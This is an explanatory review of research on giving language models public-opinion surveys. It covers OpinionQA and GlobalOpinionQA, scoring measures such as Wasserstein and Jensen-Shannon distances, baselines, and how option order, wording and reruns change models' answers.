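# Whether language model survey responses are stable across survey instruments and populations

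## Giving a language model a survey written for people

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models, and people ask them questions that have no correct answer, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. Since about 2023, researchers have studied the replies by giving models opinion surveys written for people and comparing the models' answers with the human results. A typical finding is that a model answers more like American liberals than like conservatives. Such a finding comes from one questionnaire, one group of people and one version of a model, and it may not hold when any of these changes.

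Researchers first studied language models' opinions with cruder tools, including political quizzes from the internet and questions that other models had generated. They also knew that chatbots would generate one-sided answers, such as one from DeepMind's Sparrow opposing the death penalty. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) argued that public opinion surveys were a better tool because experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, the multiple-choice format suits a model, and thousands of people have already answered, with their age, party and religion on record. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from such surveys to learn whose opinions a model's answers resemble, whether an instruction can move the answers towards those of a chosen group, and whether the resemblance is consistent across topics. In a policy brief on the same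 work, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) wrote that these questions matter in practice because text from a chatbot might shift people's political beliefs without their noticing.

Other researchers wanted models to stand in for human respondents. Both lines of work grew quickly, and Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*. They found that most studies of models' opinions used US surveys, and that most reported a mismatch between models and people. They also found that different ways of questioning a model can give different results, which raises the question of whether its survey responses are stable.

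### The questionnaire and its human respondents

A survey instrument is a questionnaire with its exact wording, answer options, option order and scale. An item is one question or statement in it. Pollsters care about exact wording. In a questionnaire on artificial intelligence, for example, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center (2025) wrote separate web and telephone versions of an item that differ only in whether the abbreviation "AI" follows the full term. An item's response distribution is the share of answers that falls on each option.

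The human figures depend on who answered. In a probability sample, the pollster randomly selects whom to invite. Pew's American Trends Panel, for example, has recruited its members from randomly selected home addresses since 2018. For one survey in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) approached 4,069 panel members and got answers from 3,488, a response rate of 86%. The rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who turned down the original invitation or later left the panel. Random selection alone therefore does not guarantee a representative sample, so Pew also weights the answers to correct for under-represented groups.

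In an opt-in sample, people sign themselves up. Pew Research Center (2026), in a report on bogus respondents, lists online advertising, self-enrolment and email lists as the usual ways people join, and considers bogus answers mainly a problem of these polls. Pollsters can correct some of the problems with opt-in samples. For *Guns* (2024), a poll of US citizens, YouGov picked members of its opt-in panel to match a random sample from a large government survey. When a researcher compares a model with "the public", the human sample stands in for the public, so a bias in the sample will look like a gap between the model and the public.

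The reference population is the group of people whose survey results a researcher compares with the model's. It can be all American adults, only Democrats, or only people over 65.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. Given a question, it continues the text in some plausible way, which may not be an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example replies written by people, and often on human judgements of its own replies, rewarding the kind that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lyman et al. (2025) call this deliberate modification through human guidance "alignment", while Santurkar and colleagues use the word for how closely a model's answers match a group's.

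Base models and post-trained models answer surveys differently. Santurkar and colleagues tested four base models and five post-trained ones, all now long out of date. One of the post-trained models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, a level of agreement that no large group of people shows on contentious questions.

### One item, from Pew's panel to a model's answer

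In April 2017 Pew gave its panel a list of things that some people blame for gun violence and asked how much each contributes to gun violence in the country. One was "The ease with which people can LEGALLY obtain guns". According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April* (2017), 30% answered "a great deal", 29% "a fair amount", 27% "not too much" and 13% "not at all", and almost nobody skipped the question.

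Santurkar and colleagues used this survey as one of their sources. A list entry makes no sense without the question above the list, so they merged the two into one self-contained sentence. They also removed formatting oddities such as words in capitals. They printed the options below the sentence in Pew's order, lettered A to D, and added E for refusing. The prompt, the whole text given to the model, ended where an answer letter should follow.

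The model then assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the researchers record the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that A gets 0.40, B 0.24, C 0.12 and D 0.04. These add up to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 went to E and to text that isn't an answer. Dividing each by 0.80 gives the model's response distribution of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which can be compared with the human distribution of 30%, 29%, 27% and 13%. Santurkar and colleagues score refusals separately. Other researchers let the model write a reply and record which option it matches, and Ma and colleagues cite evidence that the two methods can give different results.

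The two rows of percentages describe different things. The human 30% means that about three in ten adults chose "a great deal". The model's 50% is the chance that a particular letter comes next in one piece of text. It doesn't mean that half of some group holds the view. Santurkar and colleagues write of models' "opinions" for brevity, but regard them as reflections of the people involved in making the models.

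The model was also given a slightly different instrument. Pew's panel saw the item in a randomly ordered list with illegal gun sales and other suspected causes, while the model was given it alone. The model was also shown refusal as option E, whereas in Pew's 2025 questionnaire people online refuse by leaving the item blank, and telephone interviewers are instructed not to read the refusal option aloud. These differences may well be harmless for most items, but anyone who reports a gap between the model and the public is assuming that they are.

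### Default answers and simulated respondents

A model's default answer is the one it gives when nobody has told it to be anyone in particular, as in the walk-through. Researchers also describe a person in the prompt and tell the model to answer as that person would, which creates a simulated respondent. Other terms in the literature include silicon samples, synthetic respondents and digital twins.

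For another item on its list, Pew asked a random half of the panel how much gun violence in video games contributes to gun violence, and 29% said a great deal, 31% a fair amount, 27% not too much and 12% not at all. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (2023) includes a prompt that gives a model one person's other answers, followed by this item. The person thinks that illegal access to guns contributes a great deal and family instability a fair amount, and never watches programmes about guns. The model's output was "Not too much", with the explanation that nothing in the earlier answers pointed to a worry about video games.

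When a model is asked to answer as someone else, its answer is a guess that can be wrong, because there is (or could be) a real person whose answer would settle it. A default answer has no such target. It can be compared with the public's answers, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that matching the public exactly may not even be desirable. A model might lean left by default and imitate conservatives well, or give moderate answers by default and imitate everybody badly. We therefore can't infer much about the stability of one kind of answer from the stability of the other, but reports about "what AI thinks" often fail to distinguish them.

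Prompts for simulated respondents vary in how much they include about the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) separates generic personas, built mainly from demographic facts such as age and party, from digital twins, which copy particular individuals. Adding detail has not made the simulations accurate so far. Smith and colleagues tested digital twins for Pew Research Center in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) and found them poor at estimating public opinion, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

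### Repeatable and wrong

If a tape measure has lost its first two centimetres, someone who uses it to measure a 120 cm table ten times will get 122 cm each time. The tape has high reliability, which is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions. But it has poor validity, which is how far a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Measuring the table with a second tape would expose the fault, but repeating the measurement with the first never will.

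A survey of a language model can fail in the same way. A model might favour whichever option comes first. If a researcher gives it the item on legal access a hundred times, it may answer "a great deal" every time, which looks like a firm view about guns. If the researcher then reverses the options, it may answer "not at all" every time. Both sets of answers are perfectly repeatable, but they measure only a preference for the first option.

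### What might be stable

A "stable" finding can mean at least three things: the model's answer stays the same, the gap between the model and people keeps the same direction, or several models keep the same ranking. These are easy to confuse because a single study often reports all three. The invented scores below, for support for stricter gun laws on a scale from 0 to 100, show how one can stay stable while another changes.

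| | Questionnaire 1 | Questionnaire 2 | Questionnaire 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Model X | 70 | 72 | 82 |
| Model Y | 66 | 68 | 90 |
| Model Z | 62 | 64 | 86 |

Each model's score changes by only two points between questionnaires 1 and 2, and the ranking stays X, Y, Z. But all the models score above the public on questionnaire 1 and below it on questionnaire 2, because the public's score changed. Someone who had reported that "models are more in favour of gun control than the public" would have to withdraw the claim. On questionnaire 3, the models are above the public again, but their scores have jumped by 12 to 24 points and X has fallen from first place to last.

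As a check, Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options and again scored how closely the models matched various groups, with 1 for a perfect match. They concluded that the scores shifted a little but the ranking of the models held. For political moderates, only the broad ranking held. OpenAI's small base model ada stayed first, and OpenAI's four post-trained models stayed below the other five models. Among those four, however, text-davinci-003 rose from last to second, because its score fell from 0.705 to 0.687 while two of the others fell further. Shuffling the options therefore didn't change how base models compared with OpenAI's post-trained models, or which of the four came closest to moderates, but it did change the order of the other three.

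So it helps to state which of these a finding concerns before asking what it can survive. The changes that matter are these:

- Repetition: the researcher runs the same prompt again. When the answer is a set of probabilities read straight from the model, the numbers should barely move, so passing proves little. Written answers usually involve some random choice, and there the test has more bite.
- Wording: the item keeps its meaning, but the researcher paraphrases it, reorders the options or translates it.
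- Instrument: another questionnaire approaches the same subject. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 129 June 2023 Final Topline* (2023), 61% of Americans thought it too easy to obtain a gun legally, 9% too hard and 30% about right. None of these options corresponds to "a great deal", so it is unclear what giving "the same answer" as in 2017 would even mean. A researcher can still check the direction of the gap and the ranking of models.
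- Population: the item stays and the people change. Pew Research Center found that gun owners and other Americans largely agree about how much illegal access contributes to gun violence, and agree much less about legal access. A model's default answer cannot move in this test, since nothing about the prompt is different. Its gap can shrink, grow or reverse.
- Model version: the developer retrains or replaces the model, and the researcher puts the old items to the new one.

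## Measuring how closely a model's answers match people's

A researcher has to measure the gap between a model's answers and the public's before saying whether it shrank, grew or reversed. This means choosing how to get a response distribution from the model and how to measure its distance from the human one. Both choices can change the result, so two studies may disagree about a model whose answers haven't changed.

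### Getting a response distribution from a model

The standard method uses next-token probabilities, as in the earlier walk-through (a token is a short piece of text, here an answer letter). Models usually report these as logarithms. Santurkar and colleagues had text-davinci-003 answer the item on legal access to guns as a Democrat, and it returned −0.6 for A, −0.8 for B, −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Raising *e* to each power gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers around one in a million. Dividing each by their sum, 0.998, gives 55% for A ("a great deal"), 45% for B ("a fair amount") and almost nothing for C and D.

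The letters carried nearly all the probability in that example, but often they don't. Santurkar and colleagues considered an average of at least 30% on the answer letters reasonable, which can leave most of the probability on text that the calculation ignores. Companies also show only the most likely tokens, and AI21 Labs, one of the two developers in the study, returned ten. When a letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had.

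Santurkar and colleagues calculated a model's refusal rate separately by dividing the probability of E, the refusal option, by the total probability of all five letters. Refusal rates were 1.5% for Pew's respondents, 2% to 4% for OpenAI's three larger post-trained models, and 13% to 21% for the four base models. But a model that spread its probability evenly over the five letters would have a refusal rate of 20%, so the base models' rates may not reflect any reluctance to answer.

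Repeated sampling is more direct. The researcher runs the same prompt many times and counts the answers. This works even when a company hides the probabilities, and it lets the model write a full reply before the researcher sorts it into an option, but it adds random error. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tried a variant that needs only one reply, in which the model writes a string of 30 answer letters. They calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

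Refusals are a bigger problem when measuring how closely a model's answers match people's. Suppose a model refuses to answer in 60 of 100 runs and picks "a great deal" in the other 40. If the researcher drops the refusals, the response distribution is 100% "a great deal". Some researchers restrict the model's vocabulary so that it can only produce a valid option, but this hides whether the model would otherwise have refused.

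The third method is to ask the model to write a percentage for each answer option, such as "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 10%, D: 15%". Refusal appears only if it is a listed option or the model declines the whole task. The percentages estimate how some group would answer, which suits a researcher who has named a group, such as Democrats. When a researcher wants the model's default answer, no group is named, so it is unclear whose answers the percentages describe.

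The methods can give very different results for the same model. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probability a model assigned to "H" should have equalled the number in the prompt but was often far from it, while the written strings and stated percentages were close to it. They also compared five models on opinion items, using several methods for each. GPT-4's stated percentages gave the second-best result overall, with an average distance of 0.229 from the human answers, and its raw token probabilities gave the worst, at 0.550.

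Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three models answer World Values Survey items as people from particular countries. On 37% of the items, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. They measured the spread of answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 when every answer falls on one option and 1 when the answers divide evenly. It averaged 0.77 for the human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues regard stated percentages as a model's knowledge of a group and token probabilities as its behaviour. They point out that a good score for the percentages may describe an answer that the model never gives.

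In the largest comparison so far, the newer methods did better, at least for simulated respondents. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, produced 32 million answers with eight methods, ten models and four surveys from the United States and Germany. Token probabilities did poorly overall, and the researchers advise against them. Stated percentages matched groups best, and forcing a choice between valid options generally worked best for individuals. The researchers did not test whether their advice applies to default answers, and readers probably shouldn't assume that it does. Someone studying what a chatbot tells its users needs its actual answers, even if its estimate of public opinion is better.

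### From two distributions to one score

On a hypothetical item with four ordered options, 10% of people choose option one, 20% option two, 40% option three and 30% option four. One imaginary model always picks option three, and another picks randomly, with a 25% chance for each option.

OpinionQA's measure uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of moving that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 1% of the answers by two options costs as much as moving 2% by one. To turn the human answers into "always option three", 10% must move two steps, 20% one step and 30% one step, which costs 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70. For ordered options there is a shortcut. Let F(k) be the share of people who chose option k or a lower one, and G(k) the same share for the model. Then:

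W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(N−1) − G(N−1)|

For people, the running totals are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70. For the random model they are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so W = 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.40. Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity by dividing it by its largest possible value, N − 1, and subtracting from 1:

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

They then average over items. The model that always picks option three scores 1 − 0.70/3 = 0.77, and the random model scores 1 − 0.40/3 = 0.87.

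Most other measures ignore the order of the options. Kullback-Leibler divergence is one of them. With p(k) for the share of people on option k and q(k) for the model's share, it is:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(k) · log( q(k) / p(k) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two distributions match, has no upper limit, and depends on which distribution comes first. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) puts the model first. In that order, the divergence between a model that always picks option three and the human answers is 1.32 bits. If the human answers come first, the divergence is infinite, because people chose options to which the model gives zero probability.

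The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this by comparing each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance between two answer distributions runs from 0 to 1. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses 1 − JS as the similarity for its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA.

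Total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues use, is simpler. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of people and of model responses giving each answer, or the proportion of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Santurkar and colleagues avoided such measures because, when every person surveyed answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always answers "not at all".

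Mean absolute error usually applies to individuals. If person i chose option x(i) and the simulated respondent built from that person chose y(i), then:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |y(i) − x(i)|

Always predicting option three gives an average error of 0.70 options, and guessing at random gives 1.20. Researchers also take the absolute difference between the model's mean answer and people's. The mean is 2.9 for people, 3.0 for the first model and 2.5 for the second, so the models differ from people by 0.1 and 0.4.

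| Measure | Always option three | Uniformly random | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA similarity | 0.77 | 0.87 | Random |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.37 | 0.80 | Random |
| Total variation distance | 0.60 | 0.20 | Random |
| KL divergence, model first (bits) | 1.32 | 0.18 | Random |
| Gap between mean answers | 0.10 | 0.40 | Always three |
| Mean absolute error per person | 0.70 | 1.20 | Always three |

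The random model is closer to people on all four measures that compare whole distributions, although it has no opinions. A respondent who always gives the same answer to this item can score at most 0.77, by choosing option three. Having no opinion can therefore produce a higher score than having a firm one, so a close match to people's answers need not reflect an opinion.

The similarity score also doesn't show whether a model's answers are higher or lower than the public's. A model that always picks option two and a model that always picks option four both score 0.63, although the first is below the public's average and the second is above it. If a model moved from two to four between questionnaires, its score would stay the same even though its gap with the public had reversed. Testing whether a gap keeps its direction requires a signed difference, such as the model's mean answer minus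 the public's.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. Santurkar and colleagues gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the public as a whole than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

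The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All nine models were poor matches for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. These results show which groups each model matched best, but another model may match the same group better. For example, text-davinci-003 leaned liberal, scoring 0.721 on average with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. The small base model ada scored higher with liberals, at 0.798, because its answers were closer to almost everyone's.

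A model's closest group also changed with the topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and found that a model's closest group on a topic was also its closest group overall 39% to 62% of the time. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on some topics, such as religion. The researchers also told models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of a particular group. Most models then matched that group somewhat better, but the differences between well-matched and badly matched groups remained.

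GlobalOpinionQA extended the approach beyond the United States. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and gave them to one of the company's post-trained models. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions they were much more one-sided than people's answers. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

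Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond moved its answers towards that country's, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". The model's figure for that answer rose from 0.8% by default to 73.9% when it was asked how a Russian would respond. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

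Both datasets remain in use, but the findings describe models from 2023 and earlier. Later work has also questioned how to read the scores.

### Baselines for a score

Random answers can get a seemingly high OpinionQA score of 0.87, so the first baseline is a model that gives every option the same probability. Meister and colleagues found that uniform answers were an average distance of 0.363 from the human answers. The three models whose raw token probabilities they tested did worse, at 0.455 to 0.550. Putting all the probability on each group's most popular answer did worse still, at about 0.71, even though it requires knowing which answer is most popular.

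Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) built this baseline into the score of *SimBench*, a test that combines 20 datasets of human answers:

score = 100 · ( 1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, uniform) )

Uniform answers score 0 and a perfect match scores 100. Always picking option three on the four-option item would score −200. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset, because a single item with nearly uniform human answers would produce extreme scores. The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0.

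Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau, and averaged out the effects of option order. The models' answers were then close to uniform, and on average no closer to the US population's than uniform answers were. The groups that the models seemed to represent best were simply those whose answers were closest to uniform. The researchers found the same pattern on opinion surveys too. In models above 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though, post-training did seem to bring the answers closer to the US population's.

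Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched the default percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Mongolia came second, even though the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to the World Values Survey are nearly uniform, and so were the model's percentages. That similarity is enough to explain the result, though Liu and colleagues don't rule out a real affinity.

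A second baseline is the survey average, which matters most for simulated groups. Suppose a group's true answers to the four-option item are 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. Repeating the national figures, which requires no knowledge of the group, would score 0.92. A model told to answer as a member of that group has to score above 0.92 to provide evidence that it captures anything specific to the group. For individuals, Ahnert and colleagues shuffle the human answers among the respondents, which keeps the overall distribution but removes any link between a person and an answer.

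The last comparison sets an upper limit on agreement. A survey is a sample, so even a perfect model of the population wouldn't match it exactly. Researchers estimate the limit by splitting the human respondents at random into two halves and scoring one half against the other.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated answers to 22 new questions for a survey of the Baltimore area. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results. They then used rank correlation to check whether GPT-4.1 put the questions in the right order, for example from the lowest average answer to the highest. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

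| What the questions are ranked by | Two halves of the human sample | Model and full human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Spread of answers | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

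The model's correlation for employment was 0.57. Two halves of the human sample agreed no better than that, so the model did about as well as the data could show. Its correlation for average answers was higher, at 0.71, but well short of what the data could show. On ideology, conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that their order was largely noise. The model's correlation of 0.08 is still below 0.35, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstands ideology.

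Half a sample is noisier than a whole one, so two halves agree less closely than two full samples would. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If two halves correlate at r, two full samples should correlate at 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) applies the formula to differences between societies and estimates a ceiling of 0.90, with about a fifth of the variation between societies due to sampling noise. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) estimates the equivalent limit for Wasserstein distance by repeatedly redrawing respondents within each group.

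Ceilings are high for large samples and broad averages, and lower for small groups and small differences. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports a ceiling of 0.98 for country averages in the European Social Survey. Ceilings also account only for sampling error. If both halves of a panel leave out the same kind of people, their results will match but both will be wrong.

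### Better for individuals, worse for the distribution

In the four-option example, the random model was closer to the distribution of answers and the constant one was closer to individuals. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a similar split in current models. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The models predicted whether each person thought vaccines were safe and how much confidence the person had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. They used six versions of the prompt, which differed in where the party appeared and in whether the style was casual or like a formal survey record.

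Huang and Lee scored individual agreement with weighted kappa. It compares the average squared error with the error one would expect if the same predictions and answers were paired at random:

κ = 1 − (observed squared error / squared error expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the distribution they used the Wasserstein distance, in answer categories.

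On the question about federal oversight, which had three options, the formal style raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 on average but moved its distribution 0.036 categories further from the real one. With party listed last, the formal style moved GPT-5.4-mini's distribution 0.074 categories closer and Gemini 3 Flash's 0.088. A researcher who chose the formal style because it helped either of those models, then used it with Claude, would have made Claude's distribution slightly less accurate while raising its kappa.

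A model can predict more people's answers correctly and still match the overall distribution less well, because individual errors can cancel out in a total. Suppose a model predicts option three for ten people who chose option two, and option two for ten people who chose option three. The predicted distribution is exactly right, although twenty predictions are wrong. If a better prompt fixes only the first ten, fewer predictions are wrong, but option two now has ten people too many.

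Kappa can also rise without any reduction in error. When predictions become more spread out, the error expected by chance grows, so the ratio of observed error to chance error falls and kappa rises. This happened in Claude's average result, where squared error rose by 0.017. With party listed last, the formal style reduced Claude's mean absolute error by 0.044, but its distribution got worse by 0.038. Neither change quite remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

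The two kinds of accuracy seldom conflicted in these prompt comparisons. Of the 17 statistically clear changes in the Wasserstein distance, 15 were improvements. The two that worsened both involved Claude on the oversight question, although the same pattern appeared with two other formal wordings. The evidence comes from two questions and one unweighted American sample, so it shows that the two kinds of accuracy can conflict, but not how often they do.

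The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. On vaccine safety, Claude had the highest kappa of the three (0.32) but also the largest mean absolute error (0.97 categories on a five-point scale). It was relatively good at ranking people by scepticism, but it predicted that 34% would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. An ordinary statistical model using the same six facts about each person had about the same kappa and an error of 0.70.

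## Asking the same question again, reordered, reworded or translated

A score for how closely a model's answers match the public's depends on the exact prompt. If the options had been in another order, or the question worded differently, the same model might have given a different response distribution and so received a different score. Researchers test for this by changing only one feature of an item and measuring how much the answers change. Many of the best-known tests used models that are now several generations old, and tests from 2026 had different results for wording.

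### Repeated runs and the human yardstick

When a researcher reruns the same prompt, a setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so its answers are almost identical. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. Repeated runs at temperature 0 therefore can't show whether the model gave its answer a 51% chance or a 99% chance.

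Researchers have often been careless about randomness in models' answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that gave models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Eight didn't report generation settings such as temperature, and six of those eight very likely used only one run per prompt at a temperature above 0, which leaves part of the result to chance.

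*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the profiles of real survey respondents and told them to answer as those people. One of the surveys, a personality questionnaire, had three pairs of identically worded items. People gave the same answer to both items in a pair about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, including Gemma 4 31B at 99%, while Qwen3.8-27B did so 54% of the time.

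A model can repeat its answers and still contradict itself. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers 93% of the time, but when given pairs of opposite statements, it agreed with both or disagreed with both 21% of the time, compared with about 8% for people.

Whether a model should match the human 73% or exceed it depends on whom it is answering for. A simulated respondent should match it, because a new questionnaire tested on simulated respondents that never change their answers will look more reliable than it is with people. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore treat both too much and too little consistency as errors.

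Matching the 73% rate isn't enough, because a simulated respondent could do that by changing its answers at random, whereas people waver in particular ways. In one experiment, people and models said how strongly they would believe something if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed on it. Belief fell at least once as agreement rose in about 48% of the human answer sequences and in none of the models'.

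There is a better case for demanding more than human consistency from a model's default answers, because they have no human counterpart to match. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answers shouldn't change drastically when the meaning of the question stays the same, even though people's answers sometimes do, because researchers can conclude little from answers that unstable. Inconsistency also distorts results more when there is only one respondent. Pollsters can tolerate some of it because they question thousands of people and much of it averages out. In a study of a model's default answer, any effect of arbitrary choices in the prompt stays in the result unless the researcher averages over many versions of the prompt.

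### The order and labels of the options

Tests of option order change only the positions of the answer options. People's answers shift in these tests too. The 2024 American National Election Study asked how much attention people pay to politics and reversed the options for some respondents. Reversal lowered the share choosing the first category by about 4.4 percentage points. When Chidichimo and colleagues gave both versions to simulated respondents, the share fell by 10.6 points for Mistral Small and by 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed the same for Llama 4 Scout, and rose by 0.5 for Qwen. Mistral's shift was more than twice the human one, while the other three models showed little or no change. Their stability is useful for studying the models' default answers, but it is a problem for researchers simulating people because it fails to reproduce the human response to option order.

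Tests on slightly older models found larger effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 GlobalOpinionQA items to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale and, separately, varied whether the model replied with an option's number or its full text. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114, and the format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that. A claim that a model answers more like Brazilians than like Germans could therefore depend on which end of the scale came first.

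*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports an average shift of about 0.20 on the same kind of scale when models answered as members of demographic groups. The models favoured later options. *QSTN* (2025), which presents a tool for giving questionnaires to models, reports the same preference in all nine models tested. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead found a preference for the letter A, which normally labels the first option.

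These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can favour a label or a position. Researchers can separate the two by, for example, putting the letter A beside the last option and checking whether the preference moves with it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomised the position of A and found that models still had a substantial preference for it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, concludes that the size of option bias is well established but its direction is still disputed, and that the bias is specific to individual models rather than shared across model families.

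Telling a model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and neither does asking it to reason first. For models that return only text, *GYROval* describes reordering the options across runs as the only workable remedy. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses a simpler version, reversing the scale in half the runs and converting those answers back. But reversal can't cancel a preference for the middle, because the middle option of a five-point scale stays in the same place. Six of the nine models tested in *QSTN* chose the middle significantly more often on a five-point scale, and eight did so on an eleven-point scale.

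### The census experiment

A study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows how badly option bias can mislead. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income, to models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million Americans.

The researchers first gave the models each question separately, with the options in the survey's own order. Americans divide almost evenly on some questions, such as the one about sex, while nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each model's answers, however, were spread about as evenly on one question as on the other. The spread depended mainly on the model's size, with larger models giving more even answers. This suggests that the models were reacting to something other than the question.

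They then presented each question with its options in every possible order, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. (They capped this at 5,000 orders for long lists, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.) A model that responds only to the content of the options should, on average, choose each letter equally often. So for a question with k options, they measured:

A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1/k

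Every model had a substantial A-bias. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

Averaging the answers over all the orders cancels this bias. The paper illustrates the calculation with the question about giving birth. When "yes" is option A, a model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, or 88% "yes" after rescaling the two to sum to 1. When "no" is option A, the model gives A 0.80 and B 0.15, or 16% "yes". The average is 52% "yes", although few Americans have given birth in the past year.

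This averaging produced the near-uniform answers described earlier and removed the differences between small and large base models. Post-trained models still varied more from question to question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Evenly split answers undermine claims that a model resembles a particular group. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question. Its OpinionQA similarity is 0.95 with a group in which 55% say yes, and 0.70 with a group in which 80% do. It scores closer to the first group only because that group is more evenly divided. Its similarity with a group in which 20% say yes is also 0.70, even though that group disagrees with the 80% group. A model that answers a whole survey this way will appear to resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever its training data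 contained.

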